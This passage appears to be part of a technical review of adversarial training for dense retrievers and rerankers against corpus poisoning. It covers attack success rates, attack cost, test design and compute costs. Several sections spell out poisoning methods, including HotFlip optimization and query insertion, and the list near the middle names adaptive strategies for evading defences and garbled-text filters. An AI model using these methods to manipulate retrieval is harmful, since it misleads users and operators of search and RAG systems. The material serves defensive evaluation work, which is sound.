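GTE's complete resistance is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret. Its developers have not published the details of its training, so outsiders cannot tell what made it robust or whether some form of adversarial training played a part. Li and colleagues tried only one gradient-guided optimizer, and gradient masking could also explain why it never succeeded. Passages built against the other retrievers succeeded against GTE less than 1% of the time. But such transfers also failed against Contriever, which is easy to attack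 directly, so their failure against GTE does not show that its gradient is informative. A strong gradient-free search would be a better check for masking.

Li and colleagues call the white-box setting an upper bound on the attack's effectiveness, but that holds only for the attacker's access to the model. HotFlip performed poorly in *TROPT*, so a better optimizer could raise the low rates in the table and might change how the models compare.

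Li and colleagues also looked for properties that would predict robustness without an attack. In the Qwen3 family, attack success on HotpotQA with 50 passages fell from 25.1% for the smallest model to 11.0% for the largest. On MS MARCO, attacks succeeded more often against retrievers whose passage vectors pointed in similar directions, with a correlation of 0.91 across seven models. When Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to spread its vectors out, their average similarity on one dataset fell from 0.801 to 0.139, but the model became no more stable when queries changed. They report no poisoning test of that model, so developers can't yet measure vector spread instead of attacking the trained retriever.

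### Failure or higher cost

A high attack success rate after training can be read as a failure of the defence, because the attacker still gets the passage to the top, or as a partial success, because the attacker had to do more. Tamber and colleagues argue for the second reading.

A model is harder to attack if an attacker needs more edits to succeed. Whether this protects anyone depends on how much effort the easiest available attack takes, because an attacker has no reason to use a harder one.

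Strong character training raised the number of character and word edits needed to attack the retriever from 63 to 263. But an attacker with the weights would use HotFlip, for which the number rose from 16 to 24. At 256 candidates per step, that means scoring about 6,200 passages instead of 4,100, which is trivial for anyone with a copy of the model. An attacker who can see only the scores would use contextual replacements, which required scoring about 11,800 passages after the training, up from 8,700.

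Adversarial training helped the reranker somewhat more. Without it, the most efficient of these three attacks needed 62 edits on average. The most efficient attack needed 138 edits after the strongest character training, about 2.2 times as many, and 107 after the strongest HotFlip training. HotFlip itself needed 188 edits against the HotFlip-trained model, so testing with HotFlip alone would have overstated the gain.

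The added cost matters most when some other limit lies between the old cost and the new one.

An attacker who has the model's weights faces no query limit. Someone who buys access to an embedding service can usually afford thousands of requests, so needing 3,000 more after adversarial training would change little. But if the service allowed only 10,000 requests, the average contextual attack would fit within the limit before training and exceed it afterwards. An attacker who has to publish each candidate passage, wait for the search engine to index it and then look up its rank can make far fewer attempts. Thousands would be impractical even against a model without adversarial training, so the training would add little protection.

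Length limits restrict character and word edits more than token replacement. Tamber and colleagues needed 407 such edits to promote a passage about trees for the caffeine query, and the edited passage ended in dozens of misspelled copies of "natural". A cap on length would block much of that, but not HotFlip, which replaces tokens without adding any. Su and colleagues needed only 30 tokens for a whole poisoned passage.

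Filters for garbled text are probably the defense that combines best with adversarial training. If training raises the number of garbled tokens an attack needs from 16 to 24, a filter that tolerates 20 will now block it. The poisoned passages that Li and colleagues generated against DIVER mixed English fragments with Chinese, Turkish and German ones, which a simple language check would catch in an English corpus. Contextual replacements are harder to filter because they read more naturally. *TROPT* also includes attacks that optimize readability along with similarity, so an attacker who knows about the filter can search for text that passes it. No published experiment seems to have tested a filter and an adversarially trained retriever together.

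In content injection, the attacker's budget is the number of passages they can insert the query into, rather than the effort they can spend refining one passage. A low success rate per attempt may therefore give little protection. Inserting the query worked 4.31% of the time on the untrained retriever and 1.28% after combined training. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 passages would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once before training and a 72% chance after it. These figures are probably too high, because some queries are harder to attack than others, so attempts on the same query are not independent. For the reranker, combined training cut the rate to 0.03%. The same calculation gives a 3% chance, so the protection would largely hold against repeated attempts.

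Based on these figures, adversarial training makes attacks harder, but not by enough to be a dense retriever's main defence against an attacker who has the model's weights. It is more useful for rerankers, and for systems that already limit how often an attacker can try or how strange a passage may look.

### What an adequate test would include

Tests of an adversarially trained retriever should use optimizers that were not used in its training. At least one should be stronger than HotFlip, and at least one should work without gradients, so that gradient masking can't hide a weakness. Testing a model only against the attack it was trained on can overstate its robustness. When Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model against HotFlip, their strongest training lowered HotFlip's success rate from 95.3% to 42.0%, but contextual replacements still succeeded 89.7% of the time.

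Researchers should report attack success at several budgets. A reasonable rule is to increase the budget until the attack defeats the untrained model almost every time, and to show the whole curve for both models. The smaller search in the budget experiment failed against the untrained retriever in more than a quarter of attempts, which suggested that it was too weak to test a defence. For attacks with several passages, the curve should cover the number of passages as well as the number of steps. The attack must also be able to defeat the starting model, because a defence can't show any improvement on a retriever like GTE, where the attack's success rate was zero before any additional training.

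The test should include passages built for unseen queries, because an operator can't assume that an attacker will target only known ones. It should search the full corpus, because poisoning is much easier in a sample of 10,000 passages. The success rates Li and colleagues measured for one retriever varied by several points between runs in some conditions, so the test needs several runs. It also needs a control model that receives the same amount of fine-tuning without the altered passages. The SimLM trial had no such control.

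Finally, the attacker should know how the defence works and adapt to it. *TROPT* warns that weak or non-adaptive tests create a false sense of security. Attacking the trained model with its own gradient, as Tamber and colleagues do with HotFlip, is a start, and more than Kumar and colleagues attempted when they left gradient attacks out of their RAGuard tests. But an attacker who knew the training method could do more:

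- The attacker could put an advertisement into the top-ranked passage and settle for second place, which the training does not penalise.
- The attacker could insert the query three times instead of once.
- If the operator adds a filter for garbled text, the attacker could include the filter's score in the search and optimize against both models together.
- If the operator keeps the trained weights private but started from a public model, the attacker could optimize passages against the public version and submit those.

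Crafting passages against the original model and using them on its adversarially trained version is probably the most realistic attack on a commercial system. Direct transfer between different retrievers has almost always failed in tests, but an adversarially trained model and its original may be more alike than any two retrievers tested. If transfer failed here too, private fine-tuning might protect a system even without adversarial examples, at least until someone copied the model by observing its results. Li and colleagues did not test attacks crafted on such a copy, but they describe these attacks as an open threat that could come much closer to white-box success rates than direct transfer does.

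## What adversarial training costs in compute

Adversarial training takes more compute than ordinary training, mainly because the developer runs the model more times on each training example. Some methods also require preparing altered passages in advance, and changing a retriever's weights makes its stored passage vectors outdated. After training, the model uses no more compute per query than before.

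### Passes per training step

Tamber and colleagues describe the steps of each method but don't report how much compute each one uses, so the counts below are estimates from those descriptions. Each count is for one training example, meaning a query and its eight passages. A forward pass runs the model once over all these texts, and a backward pass counts as two forward passes, by a common rule of thumb. Queries are short enough to ignore (in MS MARCO they average 6 words, and passages 56), so running the model on eight altered passages counts as a full forward pass.

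| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Character edits or injected text | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| HotFlip replacement | 2 | 3 | 2.7 |
| PGD, one step from a random start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Combined | 4 | 4⅓ | 4.2 |

Training on passages with character edits or injected text doubles the compute because the model processes an altered copy of every passage as well as the original. Making the copies takes almost no computation. If the developer makes two copies of each non-relevant passage, one with an inserted sentence and one with the query added, the compute nearly triples.

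HotFlip needs an extra backward pass to compute the gradient of each passage's score before it can choose a replacement. In principle, a developer could skip this pass by reusing the gradient of the contrastive loss. A passage affects that loss only through its own score, so the two gradients point in the same or exactly opposite directions. But for easy negatives, the loss gradient may be too small to represent in low-precision arithmetic.

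The compute count for HotFlip excludes comparing the gradient with the vocabulary. This comparison adds negligible compute at a single position, but doing it at every position of a 100-token passage adds roughly a quarter of a forward pass for a BERT-sized retriever.

PGD takes slightly more compute than HotFlip, although it changes no text. It computes its gradient after randomly shifting the embeddings, so it can't reuse the gradient from the ordinary pass. FGSM starts from the unshifted embeddings, so it can reuse that gradient and needs only about twice the compute of ordinary training.

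Combined training runs all of PGD's forward and backward passes, one more of each on the altered passages, and HotFlip's gradient step for about a third of those passages. The total compute depends on the implementation: it would fall to about 3.8 times that of ordinary training if the code skipped weight gradients while computing the attacks, and rise to 5 times if it ran HotFlip's gradient step separately on all eight passages.

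### Reported training times

Combined training of the BERT-base retriever took about 20 hours on one H100 GPU. The 0.6-billion-parameter reranker took about 40 hours on four H100s, or about 160 GPU-hours. Tamber and colleagues give times only for the combined method, which they call the most demanding. Without a time for ordinary training, we can't tell how much compute adversarial training adds.

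If the estimate of 4.2 is right, ordinary training would take about 5 GPU-hours for the retriever and 38 for the reranker. But the estimate covers only arithmetic. Loading data and passing results between GPUs also take time, which may not increase in the same proportion.

A developer also has to find suitable penalty weights. Tamber and colleagues trained the retriever with five methods at three strengths each, plus one combined version and one without adversarial training. These 17 models took about as much computation as 40 ordinary training runs, based on the pass counts above and assuming that paraphrase training takes twice the computation of an ordinary run. That is roughly 190 GPU-hours for the retriever and 1,500 for the reranker, excluding any preliminary runs used to choose the strengths. Using the published settings avoids most of this work, but they may not suit a different model.

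### Passages prepared before training

Paraphrases add little compute to each training step beyond that of processing a second copy of the passage, but generating them takes a lot. The language model that wrote them, Gemma-3-12b-it, has about 109 times as many parameters as the retriever. Reading a passage and writing a paraphrase of the same length takes roughly 70 times as much arithmetic as one ordinary training step on that passage. The developer can reuse the paraphrases for every model and penalty weight, but training on them gave too little protection to justify the compute.

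Kumar and colleagues also used a language model to write their false rewrites, but they needed far fewer: 300 for Natural Questions and 3,700 for NFCorpus. With so few examples and a small encoder, this defence probably took the least compute of the defences, but it did not measurably reduce attack success.

PIAT requires an attack on each passage it alters, and Liu and colleagues altered a million. Each attack made up to 20 replacements and checked the passage's rank after each one, so the reranker may have had to score 20 million altered texts before training began. Attacking passages for all the training queries would have taken ten times as long. Liu and colleagues list the time needed to construct examples as a limitation but do not report it in hours. They also note that the ListMLE loss trains more efficiently than ListNet, though ListNet gave slightly better protection.

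Fully optimized poisoned passages take the most compute to generate. The table shows how long generating 10,000 of them would take if each passage occupied one GPU for the reported time. Li and colleagues measured the first and third times listed, and Li, Lupart and colleagues report the others, including an earlier measurement of the original method on an A100.

| Method | GPU | Time per passage | GPU-hours for 10,000 |
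|---|---|---|---|
| Original HotFlip attack | L40 | 4 hours | 40,000 |
| Original HotFlip attack | A100 | 2 hours | 20,000 |
| HotFlip with averaged queries | L40 | 15 minutes | 2,500 |
| Accelerated HotFlip, imitating one passage | L4 | 512 seconds | 1,422 |
| Search among embeddings, then reconstruction | L4 | 120 seconds | 333 |

The original attack would take more than four and a half years on one L40. Averaging the queries cuts this to about 104 days, and the search among embeddings would take two weeks on one L4. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the GPUs differ in speed and the last two methods imitate a passage instead of targeting a group of queries. The times for those two methods come from TREC DL 2019. On other datasets, the search among embeddings was between 1.4 times (short Quora questions) and 5.6 times (FiQA) as fast as accelerated HotFlip.

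The 120 seconds also exclude training the reconstruction model. Li, Lupart and colleagues trained it for five epochs on the MS MARCO corpus, processing about 44 million passages in total. Fine-tuning the retriever changes the vectors the reconstruction model learned to decode, so a developer who wants fresh negatives for the updated retriever may have to retrain the reconstruction model.

Even the fastest method is slow compared with making single edits. Generating one optimized negative for each of MS MARCO's 532,761 training pairs would take about two years on an L4. The negatives in the SimLM trial would have taken about 233 GPU-hours to generate, and they reduced attack success only slightly. HotFlip training makes an altered copy of every passage at every step and uses less than three times the compute of ordinary training.

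### Re-encoding the corpus

An operator who adversarially trains a retriever already in use has to encode the whole corpus again, because the old passage vectors no longer match the new model. Retraining a reranker doesn't require this step, because a reranker stores no passage vectors.

Tamber and colleagues don't report how long it took to encode the 8.8 million passages they searched, so the table gives a rough estimate. It assumes 75 tokens per passage, two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a GPU that performs 100 trillion operations per second, which is a conservative figure for an H100.

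| Corpus | 110-million-parameter retriever | 8-billion-parameter retriever |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (8.8 million passages) | 24 minutes | 30 hours |
| 10 billion passages | 460 hours | 33,000 hours |

Re-encoding a corpus the size of MS MARCO with a small retriever takes little compute compared with 20 hours of training, but re-encoding a web-scale corpus with a large model could take more compute than training. The operator also has to rebuild the search index and probably keep the old one running until the new one is ready.

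Any fine-tuning of the passage encoder requires re-encoding the passages, so adversarial training adds no extra re-encoding if the operator was going to update the model anyway. If queries and passages have separate encoders, an operator could train only the query encoder and keep the stored vectors. But the vectors of poisoned passages would also stay the same, which would probably limit the protection.

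### Retraining and testing

Attacks change, so a developer who retrains periodically, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, has to repeat this computation. The tools for making attacks are improving. In the Harry Potter trials in *TROPT*, for example, attacks succeeded 72% to 76% of the time. A developer can reuse inserted sentences and paraphrases from one round to the next, but may have to generate gradient-optimized passages again.

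Testing can take as much compute as training. Tamber and colleagues' most demanding test, a HotFlip attack on a three-billion-parameter reward model, took about 24 hours on one H100 for each version of the model. Combined training of that model took 36 GPU-hours.

A more robust model also takes longer to test, because the attack runs for more steps. At 256 candidates per step, the HotFlip test of the reranker scored about 4.6 million candidates without adversarial training and 13.3 million after HotFlip training. For the retriever with the strongest character training, the test with character and word edits scored nearly 20 million candidates, more than twice the number of passages in MS MARCO.

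Testing corpus poisoning for unseen queries also takes a lot of compute. With the original code, a test with 50 passages takes about 200 GPU-hours on an L40, so Li and colleagues ran that condition only once, though they repeated the smaller ones with five random seeds. Five runs with their faster version would take about 63 GPU-hours per retriever, and comparing models with and without adversarial training would double that. A developer who skips these tests saves money but won't know whether the training worked.

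### Work per query

Adversarial training doesn't change a retriever or reranker's number of parameters or kind of output, so it adds no time or compute to a search. Many other defences need extra compute for every query. RAGuard's filter, for example, has the language model generate six answers instead of one when the system retrieves five passages, and eleven when it retrieves ten. Kumar and colleagues note that batching can cut the waiting time to about that of two generations, but the language model still has to process each version of the context. Certified smoothing and RobustMask need many altered copies of each passage.

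By the estimates above, combined training of the retriever takes about 15 GPU-hours more than ordinary training. If generating one answer takes one second on a similar GPU, RAGuard's five additional answers per query would use as much GPU time after about 11,000 queries, which a busy system would reach quickly. This compares only compute, since researchers tested the two defences against different attacks. An operator could save the RAGuard filter for questions where a false answer would do serious harm.

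### Embedding models with billions of parameters

No study published by October 2026 seems to have measured how much compute it takes to adversarially train an embedding model with billions of parameters. Tamber and colleagues tested retrievers and rerankers with at most 0.6 billion parameters and describe larger models as a next step. A larger model should need the same number of passes, but each pass takes more compute.

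If GPU-hours grow in proportion to parameter count, combined training of an eight-billion-parameter embedding model on the same data would take about 1,500 H100-hours based on the retriever, or 2,100 based on the reranker. That is one to two weeks on eight GPUs. Neither estimate is reliable, because the reranker has five to six times as many parameters as the retriever but took eight times as many GPU-hours, even though it trained for one epoch and the retriever for up to two.

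Memory is a separate constraint. Training all the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model with Adam, a standard optimizer, usually requires about 128 gigabytes, not counting the memory needed for the texts being processed. A standard H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, so the developer has to split the model across several GPUs or train only a small part of it.

Two findings suggest that the total might grow more slowly. Howe and colleagues found that larger classifiers need fewer adversarial examples. The same may be true of retrievers, though nobody seems to have tested this. Tamber and colleagues avoided another search for settings by reusing the penalty weights from their three-billion-parameter reward model for one with eight billion. A judging model preferred answers from chatbots trained with the larger reward model to answers from chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model. This is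 indirect evidence that the weights carried over, since the main robustness tests used the smaller model.

Testing large retrievers is already difficult because of the compute required. In their 2026 study of retrievers built on large language models, Li and colleagues note that a realistic black-box attack would require faithful copies of several such models, and that training them takes a lot of compute. Li, Lupart and colleagues left out such copies for a similar reason. The compute required also limits attackers, but an attacker needs to copy only one model, while researchers comparing defences need to copy every model they test.
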